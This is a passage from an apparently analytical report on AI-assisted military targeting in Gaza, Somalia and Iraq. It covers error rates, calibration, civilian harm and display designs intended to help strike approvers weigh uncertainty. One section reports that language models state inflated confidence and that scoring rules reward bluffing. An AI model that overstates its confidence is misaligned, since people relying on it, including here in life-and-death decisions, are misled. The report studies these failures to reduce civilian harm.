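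The known members may not have been typical either. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Lavender probably learned mostly from better-known members, and the military then used it mainly to find junior ones. Another source said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If so, even an accurate score would have measured resemblance to a group that included civilians.

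According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected about two weeks into the war. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of the system. An error rate of 10% is high for such a large list. If it applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not affiliated with Hamas. Sampling error was a smaller problem, since the margin of error for a sample of 300 would be only about 3.4 percentage points.

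Even that error rate would have been hard to achieve. With 3,700 mistakes among Gaza's 2.3 million residents, Lavender would have wrongly marked only about one non-member in 600. If it had wrongly marked one in 300 while finding the same number of real members, about 82% of its marks would have been correct instead of 90%.

The 90% is also an average over everyone in the sample, so it may not apply to a particular man. People with ratings near 100 were presumably more likely to be members than people just above the cut-off. Suppose a system marks 10,000 people and 9,000 are members. Officers then lower the cut-off and add 5,000 people, of whom only half are members. Overall accuracy falls to 77%, and a person from the new group has a 50% chance of being a member. An officer who still relies on the original test would put that chance at 90%. The sources described such a change, saying that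 the system began to mark police officers and civil defence staff when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly.

The staff were checking for affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser test than being a lawful target, because the movement also ran Gaza's civil administration. If reviewers relied on the same phone records as the software, they could easily have repeated its mistakes. The sources said Lavender sometimes marked people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. A reviewer would need separate evidence to notice either error.

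The sample did not measure whether the military could find the right person afterwards, which Wolf treats as a separate source of error. If 90% of the marked people are members and 90% of those members still have their phones, only 81% of strikes would be aimed at a member. The sample also did not count bystanders. If every marked man were a fighter and each were at home with four relatives, 100 strikes would endanger 400 civilians even though the system's error rate would be zero.

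In a statement to The Guardian, the Israeli military (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts must independently verify each target. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes, they would need full access to the military's systems. But the denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which the Unit 8200 officer spoke of ranking people and setting a threshold, and said the military had first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. The 90% figure has weaker support because it comes only from anonymous officers.

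### When places, seasons and behaviour change

A reliability table describes only the cases in the test, and software can perform worse in places unlike those it was trained on. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) says that even varied training data may not prevent this. If developers train a system on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, its performance can get worse elsewhere.

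Human behaviour changes faster than landscape. In Gaza, changing phones often has reportedly been treated as a sign of militancy. Suppose that in peacetime 40% of an armed group's members change phones often, but only 4% of other people do. If one person in 50 is a member, changing phones often raises the chance that someone is a member from 2% to about 17%. Then a war begins, and people lose phones, break them or lend them to relatives. Now 80% of members and 60% of everyone else change phones often, so doing so raises the chance only to about 3%. A system that still uses the peacetime figures would give much higher ratings to hundreds of thousands of people because the war made them change phones. Members who learn that changing phones raises their rating can also stop doing it, which makes the people who still match even more likely to be civilians.

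Public figures for Maven show how much accuracy can vary, though they are now mainly of historical interest. In test results that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered Maven in Ukraine, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in desert. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting in The Intercept, cites Katrina Manson's book on the project as saying that the earliest models were sometimes less than 10% accurate in unfamiliar terrain.

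Current models are probably much better, but no recent figures are public. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven's computer vision, said in 2023 that Maven's detection performance was classified (Satellite Today, 2023). He added that commanders would expect object identification to be 100% accurate.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a system makes. Suppose there are 100 lorries in an area. One system flags 60 of them and nothing else. Another flags all 100 but also flags 67 other vehicles as lorries, so about 60% of its flags are right. Both could be described as 60% accurate, but the second is far more dangerous to the people in the other vehicles. Neither figure measures calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence scores match how often it is right. If 60% of a system's flags are right, scores of 60% warn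 users fairly, but scores of 95% mislead them.

Even a correct detection does not establish that the object detected is a legitimate target. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars based partly on Manson's book. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the men in it were civilians.

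### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Accuracy tests can't show whether a system makes civilians safer once a force uses it. Shabibi looked for signs of this in Somalia, where the American military introduced Maven in December 2017. The analysis compares Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
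|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose about 3.2-fold, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this increase is less certain than it looks. If the underlying risk had stayed the same and each strike was independent of the others, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four.

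Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration also loosened the "near certainty" rules for strikes in part of Somalia and let less senior commanders approve strikes. Either change could have increased the number of strikes and the risk of each one. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these effects from Maven's, especially since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

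The death counts depend on who investigates. Airwars rates a report of civilian harm as "fair" if it finds at least two credible sources and likely or confirmed military action nearby (The Intercept, 2020). For the campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents that meet this standard or that the military has confirmed. American forces have confirmed five deaths, so a study that used the official count would have almost none to analyse.

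The Somalia figures therefore don't support the claim that Maven reduced civilian harm, but they don't show that it increased harm either. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, includes no figures.

A better study would compare similar strikes with and without AI under the same rules. Secrecy may not be the only obstacle, because militaries may not record which AI outputs contributed to a strike. In February 2024, an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The strike was part of an operation against more than 85 targets, and Central Command's chief technology officer had said that Maven helped identify targets for that operation. When Airwars and The Independent asked about his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had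 been used, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer meant. Without a record of which outputs contributed to a strike, a military can't check its confidence scores against what happened, even internally.

### Confidence that language models state

Maven also includes large language models, which can produce confidence figures differently. If an analyst asked one to rate the likelihood that a building is a barracks, it might output "95%". The model generates that number as it generates any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, so the number need not be based on a count of similar cases.

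Training a model to be a better assistant can worsen its calibration. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the probabilities that the original model gave to its answers on a set of multiple-choice questions were, on average, within about one percentage point of its accuracy. After the assistant training, the gap was about seven points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that common tests also encourage bluffing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with a 20% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing.

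When researchers ask models to state their confidence, the answers can be far too high. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) gave leading models very difficult academic questions and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o got fewer than one in 20 right, and its calibration error was about 90 percentage points. All the models in the original test had errors above 70 points. In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash et al., 2025), models identified hand-drawn sketches and then estimated how many they had got right. Out of 20 sketches, Google's Gemini identified fewer than one on average, but afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14.

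Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies and answer many more of the exam's questions correctly. The exam also exaggerates overconfidence in one respect, because its organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer. A model that gave 90% confidence on every question, and was right on 90% of them, would look very overconfident on a set chosen from the other 10%. Intelligence analysts can create a similar effect if they settle the easy cases themselves and ask the model only about buildings where the evidence conflicts. An answer of "95%" may then be right much less often than the model's results on ordinary questions would suggest.

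## How to show uncertainty so that people understand it

Even accurate probabilities can mislead an approver who misreads them. People draw different conclusions from a forecast depending on whether it is shown as a percentage, a word, a range, a picture or a list of possible answers. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on bus times, cold weather and aircraft icing. A few tested soldiers or national security officials, but none of these participants were approving real strikes.

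### Seven ways to show one forecast

Suppose a system estimates how many civilians will be in the warehouse this afternoon. It gives a 40% chance of no civilians, a 25% chance of 1 to 15, a 20% chance of 16 to 30 and a 15% chance of 31 to 45. The table shows six ways to present that forecast and one way to present doubt about what the building is.

| Format | What the screen shows | What a reader can learn | Where it can mislead |
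|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "60% chance that civilians are inside" | How likely it is that anyone is there | Leaves out how many people, and what the estimate rests on |
| Frequency | "Civilians were inside in 12 of 20 similar cases" | Which past cases the number comes from | The cases may not be similar |
| Words | "Civilians are likely to be inside" | Whether the chance is high or low | Readers attach different numbers to the same word |
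| Range | "0 to 45 civilians" | The lowest and highest plausible numbers | Hides that an empty building is the most likely single outcome |
| Dot plot | 20 dots, stacked above the possible numbers of people | How likely each outcome is, by counting dots | Readers may mistake dots for people |
| Map | The warehouse and its neighbours, shaded by the chance of civilian presence | Where the risk is highest | Unobserved places can look safe |
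| Set of possible answers | "Barracks or shelter" | Which uses the software has not ruled out | The true use may be missing from the set |

### Percentages and frequencies

Readers may not know what a percentage refers to. "60% civilian" could mean a 60% chance that any civilians are inside, or that 60% of the people inside are civilians. To give a frequency, the designer has to name the cases, as in "at least one civilian was inside in 12 of 20 similar buildings".

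Counts also make it easier to combine several probabilities. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which gynaecologists worked out the chance that a woman who tests positive for breast cancer has the disease. They were told that 1% of women have it, that the test detects 90% of cases, and that 9% of healthy women get a false alarm. The share who answered correctly rose from 21% to 87% after they were trained to turn the percentages into counts. In counts, 10 out of 1,000 women have cancer and 9 of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy women. Only 9 of the roughly 98 women who test positive, or about 9%, therefore have cancer.

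This gives some support to Probasco and colleagues' preference for reporting a score as a record of past cases. But designers should use this wording only if someone has checked the cases. If software converts an untested score of 0.6 into "12 of 20 similar cases", it reports a track record that does not exist.

### Words, numbers and the American intelligence standard

Intelligence analysts usually express probability in words. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the 2015 standard for American analysts, assigns a range to each term:

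| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates confidence from likelihood. Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. A report that follows the rule might read: "Civilians are likely to be in the warehouse. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests on one report from March." Stating confidence separately lets readers distinguish between the two analysts who both write 50%, one after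 a month of observation and the other by default. Both would write "roughly even chance", but only the first could claim high confidence.

A scale of words works only if readers know it. Without one, they can take the same phrase to mean very different odds. In 1951 American intelligence warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Ten years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a plan to invade Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017), the general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy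 took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

Choosing better ranges can reduce the problem. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from evidence about how people interpret each term. Readers understood these scales better than the ones the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence were using.

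Even a word scale that everyone understands loses information. If analysts call civilian presence "very unlikely" at each of 200 sites, the expected number of sites with civilians could be anywhere from 10 to 40. Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured this kind of loss using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. When they replaced the forecasters' numbers with broad categories like those in official word scales, the forecasts became less accurate because the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained real information.

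Many officials still distrust numbers. In a 2015 memorandum, the Defense Intelligence Agency stated that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood in its products. The same agency's records classed the Minab school as part of a naval base. The usual objection to numbers is that they make a guess look rigorous.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested that objection in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. If it is right, decision-makers who see numbers should be more willing to act, give analysts' guesses too much weight, or lose interest in gathering more information. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 online participants. People who saw numerical probabilities were instead less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering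 further information. The duty to verify requires an approver to respond to doubt in the same way.

Using numbers did make participants more overconfident when they estimated probabilities themselves, especially if they were poor at the task to begin with. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. But it adds that most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect the data they would need to find and correct such biases.

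These studies support showing approvers a number, with the word beside it for readers who think in words. Analysts who supply the numbers need training and feedback. The officials were answering surveys, so their greater caution might be smaller in a headquarters where superiors expect a certain number of strikes.

### Ranges and dot plots

A range is better than a single casualty figure, but it can mislead in two ways. First, readers may not know how much of the probability it covers. In the warehouse example, "0 to 30 civilians" covers 85% of the probability and leaves out a 15% chance of 31 to 45 people, so a reader who takes 30 as the maximum will underestimate the worst case. Second, a range does not show which values inside it are more likely. Many people would guess that the middle of "0 to 45" is the best estimate, although the building is more likely to be empty than to hold 16 to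 30 people. Padilla and colleagues report that simple interval plots regularly cause errors, and that even professors and physicians have misread them.

A quantile dot plot shows the whole forecast as a small number of dots, each representing an equal chance. With 20 dots, each one represents a 5% chance. For the warehouse, eight dots would stand above "nobody", five above "1 to 15", four above "16 to 30" and three above "31 to 45". An approver who wants the chance of more than 15 civilians counts seven dots and gets 35%.

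In *When(ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) designed these plots for phone screens that show when a bus will arrive. People's probability estimates were about 1.15 times as variable with a smooth curve as with dots, a modest gain for the dots. The plots also helped people make better decisions, which matters more. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose when to leave for a bus and paid them according to the results. With 50-dot plots, people earned on average 97% of what they would have earned with perfect decisions, 5 percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty information. Their results also varied less from one decision to the next, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 4 points less than for people without that information.

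Written probabilities did worse, and how well they worked depended on which probability the text gave. "An 85% chance that the bus comes after 8.05" helps a passenger who can reach the stop at 8.05 but is less useful to one who needs ten more minutes. Similarly, "35% chance of more than 15 civilians" on a strike display suits a force that must refer a case to a higher level at 15, but it is much less useful if the limit is 5 or if the lawyer wants to know how bad the worst case is. Readers of a dot plot can choose their own cut-off.

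Practice alone will not teach commanders to read the dots well, because a commander may never find out how many people were in a building. Bus passengers who misjudge a forecast soon find out, because they miss the bus. If nobody has any basis for estimating how many people are inside a building, the display should read "unknown" rather than show 20 dots based on a guess.

### What happened when soldiers used bars and dots

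The US Army tested similar displays on soldiers, with less encouraging results. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) describes an experiment in which 36 active-duty soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets, and analyses the data from 29 of them. A simulated soldier walked towards the participant in camouflage that blended friendly and enemy patterns. The participant had to decide which side the soldier was on while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

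Every participant used three displays in turn. One showed only a box around the approaching soldier. The other two also showed the software's changing estimate on a scale from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy", one as a partly filled bar and the other as a row of ten dots. There was little evidence that the bar or the dots made participants more accurate overall.

They did seem to change which mistakes participants made. This was clearest for soldiers who wore an unmixed pattern but first appeared far away. With the box alone, participants were cautious about answering "enemy". An estimated 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" answers. With the dots, the figures were 33% and 37%, so most of that caution had gone. The bar had a similar effect. Gardony and colleagues think participants relied more on the software when they could not see well themselves.

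The estimates have wide margins of error, and participants took only 3.3 seconds on average, much less time than a planner has. But the pattern is worrying for civilians. A display of uncertainty should make people more careful when the evidence is poor, but this one may have led them to drop a careful habit and rely on a shaky estimate. One possible reason is that the dots showed which answer the software favoured but did not show the quality of its evidence, so six dots out of ten looked the same whether the camera had a clear view or a blurred one.

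### Maps

Designers also have to decide whether a map always shows uncertainty or shows it only on request. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared the two on a military map that showed the probable identities of objects that software had detected. In one version, a label beside each object gave the probabilities. In the other, users had to hover over a dot to see them. When the researchers paused a simulated operation at decision points and tested what users knew about the situation, those with permanent labels knew more. The sample was small and the study compared only two designs, but the result suggests that a warning about old data should always be visible on the map.

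The colour-coded sector map that Israeli officers reportedly used in Gaza could not show a crowded building in a mostly empty sector. A green sector may also look like permission to attack, which a neutral colour scale for the chance of civilian presence would avoid. Unobserved areas should have their own pattern, such as grey stripes, because a reader could easily mistake a blank area for an empty one.

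### Sets of possible answers

A classifier can also show uncertainty by listing every plausible answer, with a longer list signalling more doubt. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long the list should be. Developers run the classifier on cases with known answers and choose a cut-off score so that the list contains the right answer in, say, 90% of them. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15 and a building scores 0.55 for barracks, 0.30 for shelter and 0.10 for grain store. The screen shows "barracks or shelter". If barracks scores 0.92, the screen shows only "barracks".

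Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this in a preregistered randomised trial. Some participants got lists of possible answers that were longer when the software was more uncertain. Others got lists of a fixed length that contained the right answer equally often. The first group was more accurate, so varying the length seems to have helped.

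The trial does not show that lists work better than percentages. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that nobody has a clear account of how the two compare, and that even an ideal decision-maker would have no single correct way to use a list. Someone who sees "barracks or shelter" might treat the two as equally likely, prefer the first, or ignore the list. The law of war suggests a more definite use, in which any civilian answer on the list gives the approver a doubt to resolve before an attack.

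The 90% guarantee also has a serious gap, because it is an average over all cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 vehicles are ambulances. If the lists include the right answer for 900 of the other 950 vehicles but for none of the ambulances, they still meet the guarantee. Developers can check coverage separately for each protected category, but the guarantee fails if the war differs from the test cases.

### Confidence that changes from case to case

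Most of the formats above can show either a system's average reliability or its confidence in the present case. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) compared the two with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with software that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the software was overall. The others saw its confidence update continually. According to conference slides by Taylor, their display showed both the current level and how it had changed over time.

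Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the software's accuracy more precisely. Being willing to reverse matters most for strikes, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack can be met only if someone notices that the evidence has changed. An approver who sees confidence fall from 95% to 80% in ten minutes has a reason to ask why.

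An earlier experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared displays that described an icing problem with displays that told pilots what to do. It divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, one of which had no aid, and each pilot flew 20 approaches. Both kinds of display helped when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, and the loss was greatest with displays that gave instructions. Sarter and her co-author concluded that displays describing the situation may be safer in high-risk work unless the software is perfectly reliable. For a strike display, this favours "use last confirmed four years ago" over "valid target".

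*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian research on a problem closer to targeting. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply identifies a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a neutral person, or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken. Suppose half of 100 soldiers are friends and 80% of the friends' transponders work. Forty friends reply, and 10 of the 60 soldiers who don't are also friends. A soldier who doesn't reply therefore has a one-in-six chance of being a friend. The base rate matters here too. If 80 of the 100 are friends, the chance rises to 16 in 36, or 44%. Civilians carry no transponders, so the device cannot distinguish them from enemies.

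Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether people rely on such a device to the right degree. They used how often each participant in a simulation shot enemies and how often the participant shot friends to calculate how well the participant told the two groups apart and how readily the participant fired. They could then compare that readiness with the best possible level for a device of known reliability. Participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves, but their trust and reliance became more appropriate when the researchers told them the true figure.

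Neyedli and colleagues then tested ways to display the figure. In one design, the symbol for a target's identity became dimmer and more broken as reliability fell, and participants using it were better at telling friends from enemies. Participants also relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol showed both identity and reliability than when the two appeared separately. This supports showing uncertainty beside the claim it applies to.

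### Better trust without better decisions

People can learn to trust a system at the right times and still make no better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. Each time, they made their own prediction and then chose between it and the software's. Some also saw a message that the software was right "N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

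As the message's designers hoped, workers who saw it adopted the software's prediction more often when the software's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to adopt it less often when that confidence was below 60%. Workers who did not see the message trusted the software about equally whatever its confidence. But the final predictions were no more accurate with the message than without it.

The likely reason is that the workers and the software were less accurate on the same cases. The workers were right 65% of the time and the software 75%, and the software did better at every level of confidence. When its confidence was low, the workers correctly trusted it less, but their own guesses were no better than the software's. The researchers also told some workers that they had a fact the software lacked, the person's marital status, but this made no significant difference to how they used the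 software.

For targeting, the result suggests that a low score does little to help an analyst who can only look again at the same image. The analyst needs information the software did not have, which might come from a call to an aid group or a note in another database. A display should therefore pair each important doubt with a source that could resolve it.

Explanations can do harm if they make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a chart showing how each fact had contributed to the prediction did not improve trust or accuracy, although only nine people saw it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar problem with newer methods. Participants gave an answer, then saw an AI system's answer and, after that, an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after the AI's answer and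 was 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence increased. They had learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many of them were rejecting good advice. Judging from its statistics, this study had only about 27 participants.

In the same experiment, participants' odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence in their own answer. One extra point would lower a 50% chance of switching to about 37%. An approver who has already decided that a warehouse is military may therefore resist contrary information on a display, which is a reason to show the evidence before asking for a judgement.

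Testers need to record the decisions users make with a display, because asking users whether they trust it is not a good way to evaluate it. A 2026 report by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that what aviators said about their trust in automation was not enough to predict how they used it.

### One combined score or separate statements

Designers still have to decide whether to merge doubts about target status, civilian presence and the evidence into one figure. The case for merging is that people combine probabilities badly, especially under pressure. Few approvers would work out in their heads that 90%, 70% and 95% combine to about 60%. Software can do this instantly, and can account for links between the risks if it has data on them. One figure is also quick to read and easy to compare with a threshold, while an approver with hundreds of cases may stop reading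 any extra lines.

A single combined score can describe situations that call for different responses. Suppose site A is certainly empty but has only a 60% chance of being military, while site B is certainly military but has only a 60% chance of being empty. Both get a combined score of 60%. An attack on site A has a 40% chance of hitting a civilian object, so the approver needs to find out who uses the site. Site B is a lawful target, but people may be inside, so the approver needs to watch the building, wait, or weigh the expected harm. Being empty does not make a building a lawful target, so certainty that no civilians are present cannot make up for doubt about whether the building is military.

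CNA and *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) both report that forces that harm civilians by mistake have often either failed to detect them or taken them for fighters. A score that combined the two risks would hide which error an approver was about to make.

Padilla and colleagues tested whether people can use several statements of uncertainty at once. In their task, participants decided whether to send emergency aid to alpaca farmers in Peru before freezing nights. All of them saw a dot plot of the forecast temperature, and some also saw how confident the forecaster was. Participants made more cautious decisions when the dots were more spread out, and also when the forecaster's confidence was low. The researchers therefore recommend showing both. However, their participants had only two things to combine and faced no enemy.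 An officer who is unsure about a suspected threat might think that attacking is the cautious choice. For target status, the law requires that a person or a normally civilian object be treated as civilian when there is doubt, and the status line should make this clear.

In Neyedli and colleagues' experiment, participants did better with one symbol than with two. The single symbol showed identity and reliability as different features, so the experiment supports placing related facts together rather than multiplying them into one number. The better design is therefore separate statements on one short card. Software could still calculate a combined figure in the background to pick out cases for a second reviewer, as long as the reviewer then sees the separate statements.

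### A mock-up for an invented warehouse

The simplest display of the warehouse might look like this:

```
SITE 14, WAREHOUSE                     MILITARY 90%
```

A fuller display of the same site could be:

```
SITE 14, WAREHOUSE                     6 May, 14:10

STATUS        Disputed. Presumed civilian until resolved.
  Military    Target record: army depot.
              Military use last confirmed 4 years ago.
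              Army-type lorry outside in image of 5 May.
              (The 90% score is for the lorry only.)
  Civilian    Grain company's sign in photo of 2 May.

CIVILIANS     0 to 45 people at 15:00
              Each dot is 1 chance in 20.
  Nobody      o o o o o o o o
  1 to 15     o o o o o
  16 to 30    o o o o
  31 to 45    o o o
  Change      The chance that anyone is inside is 60%.
              It was 45% at 13:30. Two family cars arrived.

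EVIDENCE      Weak. One 10-minute drone view, none indoors.
              Nobody has watched the site since 13:55.

NOT CHECKED   Aid groups, public maps, use at night.

NEXT CHECK    Call the local aid coordinator: 20 minutes.
              If she knows of nobody, 60% falls to 23%.
              Take a new drone image: 5 minutes.
              If it shows nobody, 60% falls to 55%.
```

The last lines compare how much each check could reduce the doubt. Suppose the coordinator would know about people in the warehouse 80% of the time, the drone would detect them only 20% of the time because most would be indoors, and neither would report people who are not there. A negative answer would still leave some chance that civilians are present, as with the sensor that detects nobody: 23% (12 in 52) after the call and 55% (48 in 88) after the drone image. The image is four times as fast, but the call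 reduces the doubt far more. The coordinator might also know what the building is for.

Each part of the card serves a duty in Additional Protocol I, but the experimental support is uneven:

| Part of the card | Legal duty | Support from experiments | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, with dated evidence on both sides | Presume civilian status in case of doubt; verify the target | Sarter and her co-author found that describing a situation did less damage than giving instructions when the software was wrong | That dates and opposing evidence lead approvers to question an old record |
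| Note that the 90% is for the lorry | Verify the target | Neyedli and colleagues found that reliability information worked best beside the claim it qualified | That a short note stops approvers from applying the score to the building |
| Range and dots for civilians | Refrain from disproportionate attacks; choose means and methods that reduce harm | Fernandes and colleagues found better decisions about buses | That dots also help with numbers of people, and with more at stake |
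| Change since 13:30 | Cancel or suspend if the facts change | McGuirl and Sarter found fewer stalls and more reversals among pilots | That commanders reverse an approval as readily as pilots change a procedure |
| Strength of the evidence | Verify the target; take constant care | Padilla and colleagues found that people used forecaster confidence as well as the forecast | That the effect survives time pressure and applies to attacks |
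| What nobody checked | Do everything feasible to verify | No direct support from the experiments above | That a visible gap prompts a check; the Minab strike shows the need but did not test the remedy |
| Next check and its duration | Take feasible precautions | Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that numbers made officials more open to gathering information | That naming a check and its duration makes approvers carry it out |

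The card would probably suit a planned strike better than a fast one. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, a small study of software that helps airline pilots choose where to divert, pilots refused to work out during an emergency how far to trust a system. They seemed to prefer discreet hints about relevant facts to a ranked list of options. For a decision needed within minutes, a shorter card might keep only the disputed status, the number of civilians and the fastest useful check. Commanders would need to see the full card in training to know what the short one leaves out.

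## Why users pass over warnings, and what can make warnings count

A warning protects people only if someone acts on it. Before the Minab strike, senior American officers reportedly approved target lists despite notices that old records needed checking. People also pass over warnings in hospitals and cockpits, where researchers have studied the problem for decades. Some trust the machine too much to check it, while others have learned that most warnings are false, have no time to check, or answer to someone who wants more targets.

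### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads people to follow bad advice and to miss problems the machine did not point out. Staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence about Minab may have made the second kind of mistake.

Experience only partly protects users from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced graded about 20% correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

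Organisations can also train people to trust a system too much. Stewart and Hinds, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which twice fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 after classifying them as incoming missiles. Investigators found that "operators were trained to trust the system's software".

The largest study of automation bias in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an adversary. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much,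 and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

A short training course could therefore move an officer from mild distrust to too much trust. This is an inference, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not train anyone. Their participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. But the result is a reason to test how a course affects officers' decisions before assuming that it helps.

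### Warnings that are usually false

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might harm a patient, for example because two drugs interact. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts.

Many of those overrides were sensible. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied more than 157,000 alerts in outpatient clinics, of which doctors overrode 53%. The researchers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts but 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Doctors dismissed more than three-quarters of both kinds, so they seem to have developed a habit of dismissing alerts that was harmless for allergies but dangerous for patients with poor kidney function.

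The number of alerts matters as well as their quality. Ancker and colleagues (2017) followed 112 primary-care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit. If that rate holds, a reminder that arrives with four others is about a quarter as likely to be accepted as one that arrives alone (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

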